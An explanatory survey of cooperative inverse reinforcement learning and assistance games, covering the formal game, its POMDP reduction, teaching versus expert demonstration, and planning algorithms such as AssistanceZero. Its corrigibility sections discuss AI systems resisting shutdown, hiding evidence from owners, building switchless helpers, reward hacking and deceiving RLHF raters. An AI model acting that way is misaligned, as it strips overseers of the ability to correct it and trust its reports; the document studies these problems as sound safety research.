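# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an agent design and as an analytical framework

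## The problem assistance games address, and two ways to read them

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that is trying to help them. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the machine has to learn what the person wants while acting on their behalf. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, and for some years researchers called it CIRL, after the paper's title. Many readers took it as a plan for building safe assistants, reasoning that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them correct it. The model can also help researchers work out what goes wrong when machines learn goals from people. Evidence against the plan need not count against using the model for this kind of analysis.

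### Objectives that people get wrong

Work on artificial agents usually begins with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that maximizes the agent's total reward.

The problem is writing a reward function that matches what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, in which the designer of a vacuum robot wants a clean floor and rewards the action of cleaning up dirt. A robot that cleans the room once collects a few points and then can't get any more. The optimal policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, because this collects points for as long as the robot runs. The fault is in the reward function, since the robot has correctly learned to maximize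 it.

In a laboratory, people catch such mistakes and fix them. Hadfield-Menell, in an interview with Filan (2021), pointed out that researchers have long tuned objectives by trial and error, where a bad run at worst breaks some hardware. Outside the laboratory, the details of an objective often have to be right the first time.

Economists know a similar problem from employment, where an employer rewards one thing while hoping for another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see an important difference in that a machine, unlike an employee with desires of her own, has only the objective its builders give it. The misalignment therefore comes entirely from what the builders know and the machine doesn't. If the builders could state the right reward function, they could simply program it in.

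### Learning the objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to avoid writing a reward function by hand. It does the reverse of planning, taking behaviour and producing a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets the problem up as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, a machine that watches people vacuum should learn that they want a clean floor, because they don't empty the dirt back onto it.

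In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that several reward functions typically fit the same policy. For example, a woman who walks to a café every morning may want the coffee or the walk. They also stress that an IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, usually called the human model for short, which is an assumption about how people's preferences relate to their behaviour.

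Suppose a machine is unsure whether a person prefers coffee or tea. Its prior is the probability it gives each possibility before it has seen her do anything, say one half. Then she makes coffee. The posterior is the probability after that observation, and how much it differs from the prior depends on the human model. If the machine assumes that she always does what is best for her, it becomes certain that she prefers coffee.

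People slip, however, so researchers often assume a noisily rational human, who mostly chooses well and sometimes doesn't. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a very simple version: the person takes the best action with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε, and otherwise picks at random. A common alternative is the Boltzmann form, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use for a person acting alone:

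$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)$$

Here θ, the reward parameter, specifies what the person wants. Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts well afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Suppose her preferred drink is worth 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, she makes her preferred drink about 73% of the time, and one cup of coffee raises the machine's confidence that she prefers coffee from 50% to 73%. With β = 3, the same cup raises it to 95%. With β = 0, her choices are random and the machine learns nothing from them. How much the machine infers from a choice therefore depends heavily on the builder's guess about how reliable people are.

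### Two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning

A robot could use IRL to get its objective by watching people, learning their reward function, and acting on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this approach.

One problem is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. If it learned from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, it would want coffee for itself. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine and then washes its own face, when its owner would like it to make the coffee while she washes hers. This is easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be reward for the human, and what it learns about her should only make it better at pursuing that.

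The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But quickly making a cup of coffee in front of a passive robot is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow any of this, because it limits the human to demonstrating and the robot to watching.

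Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a case in which efficient behaviour can't get the message across at all. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already in place. If the goal is shape A, the only efficient next move is a block at the side. If it is shape B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants A and places her block at the side. Let *b* be the robot's prior probability for A. A robot that assumes perfectly efficient behaviour gives her move probability 1 under A and ½ under B, so Bayes' rule yields

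$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When *b* is below one third, the posterior stays below one half. With *b* = 0.3, for instance, it is about 0.46, and the robot completes shape B. Placing a block on top would have been worse, since that move only makes sense for B. The person has no way to get the shape she wants. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

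Two people building together could resolve this easily. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top, because a block at the side might mislead her partner. A partner who expected this would read a block at the side as a sign of A. The moves carry more information when each player takes the other into account.

### From hidden goals to a game with two players

CIRL builds that mutual awareness into the problem. The human knows θ, the robot doesn't, and both receive the human's actual reward. The human teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises that reward, without any rule requiring them to.

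For the robot, this is a decision problem with hidden information. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts over time, sees only part of the state, and keeps probabilities over the rest. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) had already applied it to assistants in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In one of their tests, a computer user clicks through directories towards a folder that the assistant doesn't know. The destination is the hidden part of the state, each click is evidence about it, and the assistant tries to offer useful shortcuts. They named the general model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Fern and colleagues had described an "assistant POMDP" in an earlier paper with the same title.

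The 2016 CIRL game changed the hidden-goal model by making the user a second player who, like the assistant, chooses a policy. In the hidden-goal model, she is part of the environment, and the assistant predicts her habits. Treating her that way leaves no means of representing her reason to teach the assistant.

"Assistance game" has since become the more usual name. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives CIRL as another name for the same framework, while *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits both the hidden-goal paper and the CIRL paper with introducing assistance games. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games, and described the real situation as one with many people and changing rewards. Recent papers generally don't make this distinction.

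### Corrigibility

The hope that assistance games would make machines safer depends on corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting, evading or manipulating them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued that an agent maximising almost any fixed objective has a reason to resist both. The vacuum robot, for example, earns no reward after its owner switches it off. If it is clever enough to understand the switch, it can earn more by keeping her away from it.

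Soares and colleagues set out four conditions that a corrigible system must meet at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

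These conditions require more than stopping on command. A vacuum robot violates the second condition if it stops when its owner presses the switch but hides the dumped dirt so that she never thinks of pressing it. A robot violates the fourth if it builds a helper robot with no switch.

An uncertain assistant seems to get at least some of this without extra design. If it isn't sure that its owner likes what it is doing, her reaching for the switch is evidence that she doesn't, and stopping then serves her reward. A year before the CIRL paper, Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty about the objective would be enough. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and expect to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people and will learn, for example, whether opiates or stimulants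 work better. It will still resist when the programmers try to stop it drugging everyone, because they are objecting to the way they told it to judge satisfaction, and it was never uncertain about that.

### The design reading and the analytical reading

On the design reading, one should build an assistant that solves the game, at least approximately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper with a similar hope, for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Achieving this requires three claims to be true.

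Builders must be able to specify a reward space Θ (the set of values of θ that the assistant considers possible), a prior over that set, and a human model. Fern and colleagues acknowledged that their developer no longer scripts the help for each case but has to supply a model of the domain and the user, or a way of learning them. People can do this in a contained setting. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a building game modelled on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. There, θ is the arrangement of blocks that the player wants, the distribution over goals comes from a dataset of houses, and the human model comes partly from imitation learning. It's much less clear what would replace the house dataset for an assistant that helps with anything at all.

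Builders must also compute a good policy from those ingredients. Exact solutions are intractable in general, because the assistant has to plan while keeping track of every goal that might be the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this and the difficulty of modelling people as reasons assistance games had stayed in toy settings. Their approximate method significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed to finish a building. This is decent evidence that approximation can work when the goals are highly structured.

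The remaining claim is that the assistant still defers to people when some of its components are wrong. Safety depends on this claim, since people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that the claim is false, because an assistant with a mistaken reward function may have no incentive to obey an order to shut down. The Minecraft results offer little evidence on this question. That assistant did learn from corrections (it lowered walls after a player broke a block), but the true goal was always an arrangement of blocks, which is the kind of goal it had considered from the start.

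On the analytical reading, the game is a way to define good assistance, separate the assumptions involved, and predict incentives. This reading is less demanding than the design reading because it doesn't require anyone to build a machine that solves the game.

By this definition, a good assistant gets the human as much reward as possible under her true θ, given what it can find out. This differs from earning her approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can mistakenly favour unhelpful behaviour, so a model can be rewarded for deceiving them. An assistant judged by θ itself gains nothing from a good rating for a bad answer. This difference in incentives is clear without solving any game.

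Separating the assumptions helps diagnose why an assistant did the wrong thing. Its reward space may have omitted the true reward, its prior may have given that reward too little weight, or its human model may have led it to misinterpret the evidence. In the block-building case, the reward space included the true reward and the person made no mistake. The robot went wrong because it combined a lopsided prior with a human model that didn't allow for the person teaching it.

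Once the game's components are specified, one can study each player's incentives before anyone has built the system, for example whether a player benefits from asking a question or ignoring an order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proposed this use, in the same conclusion where they look forward to machines converging on the right purpose.

A negative result therefore affects the two readings differently. A proof that a slightly wrong prior leads an assistant to ignore its off switch would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to build such an assistant, but it is the kind of result that someone using the game as an analytical tool hopes to find. The analytical reading can fail for a different reason, which is that the systems people actually train may not keep anything like probabilities over θ, or act on them. In that case, an incentive derived from the game may be of little use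 for predicting how those systems behave.

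## How the game is defined and what its best solution looks like

A small cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the definition. A human and a robot share a kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot doesn't know which. The human can't tell it, because the task is meant to capture the difficulty people have in saying what they want. In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

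### Elements and order of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a list of elements. With H for the human, R for the robot and *r* for the reward function, it is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | The possible states of the world, which both players can see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
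| A^H and A^R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The amounts go up by whatever the two have prepared |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which only the human can see | Sandwich, soup |
| r | The reward, given the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
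| P₀ | The probability of each combination of starting state and θ | Nothing is ready, and each meal has probability one half |
| γ | The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 | With γ = 0.9, finishing a round later makes the meal worth 10% less |

A draw from P₀ sets the starting state and θ, and θ stays the same for the whole game. In each round, both players observe the current state and choose their actions. Both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and T determines the next state. Suppose the human wants soup. In the first round, the robot prepares bread and she prepares tomatoes. The reward is 0 because no meal is finished. The state is now one unit of bread and one of tomatoes, and the robot has seen her choose an ingredient that doesn't belong in a sandwich.

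The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, and the human's can also depend on θ. Rewards count towards the robot's total, but the robot can't observe them as they arrive, because a single reward might reveal θ.

In this definition both players act at the same time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead let the human act first in each round, so the robot can respond to her immediately. The original definition also covers turn-based games, if the waiting player's only option is to do nothing.

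A solution is a pair of policies, and its value is the expected total of discounted reward:

$$V(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The expectation weights each θ by its prior probability, so an optimal pair can still serve a person with unusual wishes badly.

Both players know P₀. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this strange, because a person doesn't draw her own wishes from a distribution, and suggested treating P₀ as the robot's prior. That reading is sensible, but the human still needs to know the prior to predict what the robot will conclude from her actions.

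### Turning two players into one planner

Finding an optimal pair of policies is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a planning problem in which several actors see different things and share one reward. In general, the known algorithms for these problems take doubly exponential time. One reason is that each actor has to track what the others might have seen and what they might believe. An assistance game is easier because both players see every state and every action. The only private information is θ, which the human knows from the start.

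*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) provided a way to exploit this. In its simplest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, then output a bit. Each controller needs an output for four possible inputs, which makes 2⁴ = 16 strategies per controller and 256 pairs to compare. The method adds a coordinator who sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a rule for turning its private bit into an output. Each controller has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can look for the best pair separately for each value of the shared bit, so there are 32 pairs to check instead of 256.

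In the kitchen, the coordinator would watch everything that happens without knowing the recipe. In each round, it would give the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as preparing bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The coordinator would be the only decision-maker, and it would face an ordinary POMDP in which the hidden state is the world state together with θ and the observation is the human's action.

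This works only if the coordinator can achieve exactly what the two players can. Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that it can in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. For any pair of policies, the coordinator can work out from the history what the robot would do and what the human would do under each θ, and issue those instructions. Conversely, both players have seen everything the coordinator has, so each can repeat its calculation. The robot then takes the action assigned to it, and the human takes the action assigned to the θ she knows.

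In this proof, the robot can simulate the coordinator even though the coordinator's output includes a rule for the human. The robot can compute the whole rule without knowing which line applies, and it needs only its own part of the output to act. One conference reviewer thought the proof was either wrong or unclear because they believed the robot couldn't run this simulation.

The resulting POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. If the kitchen can hold zero, one or two units of each of three ingredients, there are 27 world states, and with two possible recipes, there are 54 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each actor's history of observations, which gets longer every round.

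The coordinator chooses among |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| combinations, because a decision rule must specify an action for every θ. In the kitchen example, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations. With ten recipes and the same ingredients, there are more than four million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very challenging, and Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid listing all the rules.

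### Why the robot's belief is enough

In any POMDP, an optimal planner can choose its action using only its current probabilities over the hidden states, not the history that produced them. The coordinator sees the world state, so it is uncertain only about θ, and its probabilities for θ are the same as the robot's. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief *b* about θ, and the human's action depends only on the state, *b* and θ. The human can work out *b* because she knows the prior and has seen everything the robot has.

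This makes the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history adds nothing useful for choosing an action. The belief does depend on what the robot takes the human's policy to be:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$$

Suppose she begins by picking at random among the ingredients her meal needs. She then makes bread with probability ½ if she wants a sandwich and ⅓ if she wants soup, so seeing her make bread raises the robot's probability for a sandwich from 50% to 60%. If both players instead follow the rule that she makes bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, seeing her make bread makes the robot certain she wants a sandwich. In Hadfield-Menell's version of the task, the robot also makes bread in the first round, and this rule guarantees the right meal after two rounds. Under the random policy, she might make meat, and the robot would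 learn nothing about the recipe from that if it knows she would choose meat equally often for either meal, and little otherwise.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an even smaller game to prove that an expert demonstration isn't always the best one. They call it an apprenticeship game because the human acts in a learning phase and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. In this game, each phase lasts one action.

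The human and the robot make paperclips and staples. If they make *p* paperclips and *q* staples, the reward is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The higher θ is, the more the human cares about paperclips. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

The robot's problem is simple because it will learn nothing more after its turn begins. Its expected reward for each action is the reward at the mean of its belief about θ, so it should act as if θ equaled that mean. It should make 90 staples if the mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. For example, if the robot learns from the human's action only that θ is below 1/3, the mean is 1/6, and making 90 staples has an expected value of 75.

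An expert in this setting does whatever earns her the most on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. A robot that expects this should copy her on a larger scale. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each.

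Now suppose θ = 0.49, which means the human very slightly prefers staples. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, gives the totals for the two leading options, and the third follows in the same way:

| Human makes | Her reward | Robot makes | Its reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
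| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.10 on the robot's. The expert's choice of two staples shows that she prefers staples but not how slightly, and the robot's decision depends on the size of that preference.

To find every θ for which she should do this, add up what both players make. She is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. The balanced option is always worth 51. It ties with staples when

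$$92(1 - \theta) = 51, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By the same calculation, making one of each ties with making only paperclips when 92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its responses even if it learns that she is following this new rule, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

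If she chooses one of each, a robot that still expects her to act as an expert would conclude that θ is exactly ½. If θ is actually 0.49, this conclusion is false, but the robot still does exactly what she wants. After the robot learns her new rule, it concludes only that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which is true and leads to the same action.

Writing π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π, the general result is that in some apprenticeship games

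$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to expert demonstrations. But if the robot responds this way, the human can have a reason to stop acting like an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn quickly, even if this means less immediate reward.

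The result shows that such games exist, but not that teaching usually matters much. In the office-supply game it matters very little on average. With θ uniform between 0 and 1, the average total is 69 when the human acts as an expert and about 69.27 when she teaches. If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be about 69.28. Teaching therefore removes almost all of the loss caused by the robot's ignorance, but that loss is small because the human is nearly indifferent between the two items in only about a tenth of cases.

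Another conference reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities, and in this game it does. If both had the robot's options, an expert who made 50 of each would show the robot that it should also make 50 of each, and she would gain nothing by deviating. The same holds if both have her options. The difficulty arises because an expert takes the same action on her own turn under preferences that call for different actions on the robot's turn. Either different abilities or different circumstances can cause this.

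### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a case of this kind on a map divided into squares. In the learning phase, a simulated human steers a robot that starts in the middle of the map. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The human and the robot can make the same moves, so only their starting points differ.

The reward on each square is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is strongest at one point on the map and fades with distance, and both players know where those points are. The weights make up θ, and each lies between −1 and 1. The robot infers θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats the human as noisily optimal.

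Computing the human's exact best response would have been too slow, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation. When rewards are linear like this, a robot using IRL in effect tries to match the feature totals it saw in the demonstration. The human should therefore show it the totals that it would expect from someone with her θ. If φ(τ) is the vector of feature totals along a path τ, and φ_θ is the vector the robot would expect on average, she chooses the path that maximises

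$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The left-hand term is the reward the demonstrator collects along the path. The right-hand term penalises a misleading path, and η sets the weight of that penalty. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The instructive path visits both areas, which lets the robot infer the reward much more accurately.

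The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with 3 features and with 10. It used three measures. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses by acting on the reward it inferred. The KL divergence measures how far the paths that the inferred reward predicts differ from those that the true reward predicts. The reward error is the distance between the inferred and the true reward. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the numbers, and lower is better on all of them:

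| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Reward error | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, with p < 0.0001. With 3 features, they almost eliminated regret. With 10 features, they cut regret by about 73% while reducing the reward error by only 13%. The robot evidently didn't need to get the reward function right everywhere to act much better.

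A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, while she kept giving instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to be fairly rational but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her path, while if it expects perfection, many rewards lead to the same best path and she can't show which one is right. The person in the block-building example had the same trouble, since a block at the side was a perfectly good move for either shape.

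These results come from a simulated teacher that knows which learning algorithm the robot uses. One conference reviewer complained about the lack of real data, and another asked whether the advantage might come from showing only a single path. At least part of it might, because several expert demonstrations from different starting points would probably reveal areas that one expert path misses, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment measured what happens when the human adapts to a fixed robot and didn't compute an optimal policy pair. It provides decent evidence that adapting can help a great deal, but little evidence about whether real people would adapt in this way.

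### The coordination that an optimal pair takes for granted

The coordinator in the POMDP reduction instructs both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this amounts to programming the human as well as the robot, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". They thought the solution might still help train people to be better teachers. An optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. It therefore gives an upper limit on what an assistant can achieve with her, and a robot that follows its half of the pair may do much worse if she doesn't follow hers.

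The office-supply game shows how much worse the result can be. Suppose the human cares only about paperclips, so that θ = 1. In the optimal pair, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is 92. If both players instead use a reversed code, in which making two staples means she wants paperclips, she makes two worthless staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is 90. This is slightly worse, yet neither player can improve on it alone. If she switched to making two paperclips while the robot kept the reversed code, it would make 90 staples, and the total would be 2. The same would happen if the robot had learned the reversed code and met someone who didn't know it.

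Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. In his example, a person is equally likely to like or dislike lava. The training map gives her no direct way to show her preference, but it has more than one best route. If she picks among these routes at random, the robot learns nothing about her preference and later has to guess. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If they agree that one best route means she likes lava and another means she doesn't, the robot always learns her preference, and she still takes a best route. The opposite agreement works just as well, so even a robot that has computed an optimal pair can't tell which agreement she is following.

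Letting the players adjust to each other doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayyar and colleagues describe a common procedure in control theory, in which decision-makers take turns switching to their best response until nobody can improve by changing alone. The result is generally not the best the team could achieve. *General cooperative inverse RL convergence*, a technical note, gives conditions under which players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone, but it calls these conditions "arguably very strong". The reversed code for paperclips is a Nash equilibrium, so such convergence would not rule it out.

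Alternatively, the robot can commit to a policy before the human chooses hers. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies repeated games of this form. In its maze example, the robot unlocks doors without knowing where the human wants to go. Its policy determines the maze layout, which she sees before she sets off. The two don't need to agree on a code, because she only has to find a good route through that layout. The robot learns about her goal from her route and can choose the next layout partly to learn more.

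The human in this model may also respond imperfectly, and then the pair can get less reward than an optimal pair would, even with the robot's best commitment. She still needs to know what the robot has committed to, which is easy when the policy is a maze she can look at and much harder when it is the behaviour of a general-purpose assistant.

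## Algorithms that compute an assistant's behaviour

Each goal that designers add to Θ multiplies the coordinator's options in the POMDP reduction by the number of actions the human has. Exact POMDP algorithms can take time exponential in the number of options, so the reduction alone could solve only very small games. Later methods avoid listing the options, some by solving an easier problem than the original game.

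### Working out the human's reply

Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner doesn't need to search over decision rules for the human. She knows θ and sees the whole state, so the planner can calculate what she should do once it has fixed a plan for the robot.

Exact planning works backwards from the last round, building conditional plans that each specify the robot's next action and a further plan for every action the human might take. In one such plan, the robot makes meat in the first round. In the second, it makes bread if the human made bread, tomatoes if she made tomatoes, and otherwise nothing. If she wants a sandwich, she should start with bread, since the robot will make the second unit of bread. If she wants soup, she should start with tomatoes, since the robot will make more tomatoes while she makes the bread. The planner finds these first moves by comparing four actions for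 each of the two recipes. With ten recipes, it would compare 40 values instead of about a million rules that assign an action to each recipe.

In symbols, let *s* be the world state together with θ, and let σ be a plan in which the robot does *a^R* now and follows the plan *v(a^H)* after the human does *a^H*. The value of σ in *s* is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

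This is a Bellman update, the standard step that computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations. The new part is the maximum over *a^H*, which represents the human's choice under that θ. Malik and colleagues prove that planning with this update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|.

The update also allows for a human who makes mistakes. The planner can average over her actions, weighted by their probability, instead of taking the maximum. This only requires that the probabilities depend on her Q-values, as they do in the Boltzmann model. Her Q-values already account for how the robot will respond, so she can still teach the robot when her choices are noisy.

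For a kitchen with two ingredients, the times to find the robot's optimal policy were:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours. The same idea speeds up approximate planners. In kitchens with six or seven ingredients, a tree search using this idea was the only one of three methods to solve the problem within 30,000 iterations.

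These solutions involve teaching. In one of them, the robot starts with meat, and the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich. The optimal pairs always made the right meal, while pairs using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

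Much of this advantage depends on whether the human teaches the assistant. In simulations with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as though she were cooking alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time, and only about 40% if her choices were also noisy.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot to see whether people teach robots. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and the other to expect ordinary demonstrations. The difference in success across all tasks was marginal (p = 0.08), but with five recipes the robot that expected teaching did significantly better. Ten participants preferred it. The participants knew which robot was which, most had technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two rounds, so this is weak evidence about how people would behave with an assistant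 at home. Still, many said they had acted the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly, which suggests that some teaching comes naturally.

The modified update still evaluates every plan under every θ, which is easy with six recipes but impossible in a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### Planning for 10^400 possible buildings

Laidlaw and colleagues' building game uses a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The player and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions when every location and block type is counted, although few are valid at any moment. The reward for each step is the reduction in the number of edits needed to complete the player's target building, so a correct edit gives a reward of 1 and an incorrect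 one gives −1.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it. This is easier than finding an optimal pair of human and assistant policies, because the human is treated as part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal model.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant easily learned to build a known house, but it was no help when the house was unknown. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Several changes, including a reward for only the assistant's own edits, raised its share of the building from 0% to about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting and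 making the edits itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones more. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules. An assistant can't simulate the player in the same way, because the next state depends on what she does and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of play:

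- which assistant actions are worth exploring
- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the human will do next

In each simulated step, the search selects an assistant action and draws a human action from the network's prediction. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

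Here *h* is the history before the step and *h′* is the history after it. Since *h′* includes the human's simulated action, the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting to see what she does.

The network learns from simulated games to make its first prediction match the actions that the search favours, and its other three match what happened in the game, including the true θ. The simulator can supply θ because it selected the house.

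### Why such a large reward space was manageable

The average above has more than 10^400 terms. AssistanceZero avoids summing them because its network predicts each location separately. There are 1,100 locations with ten possibilities each (nine types of block, or empty), so the network outputs 11,000 probabilities.

The reward also splits up by location, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that location. If the network assigns a probability of 70% to stone and 30% to empty, placing stone earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If it assigns 40% to stone and 60% to empty, placing stone loses 0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to wait.

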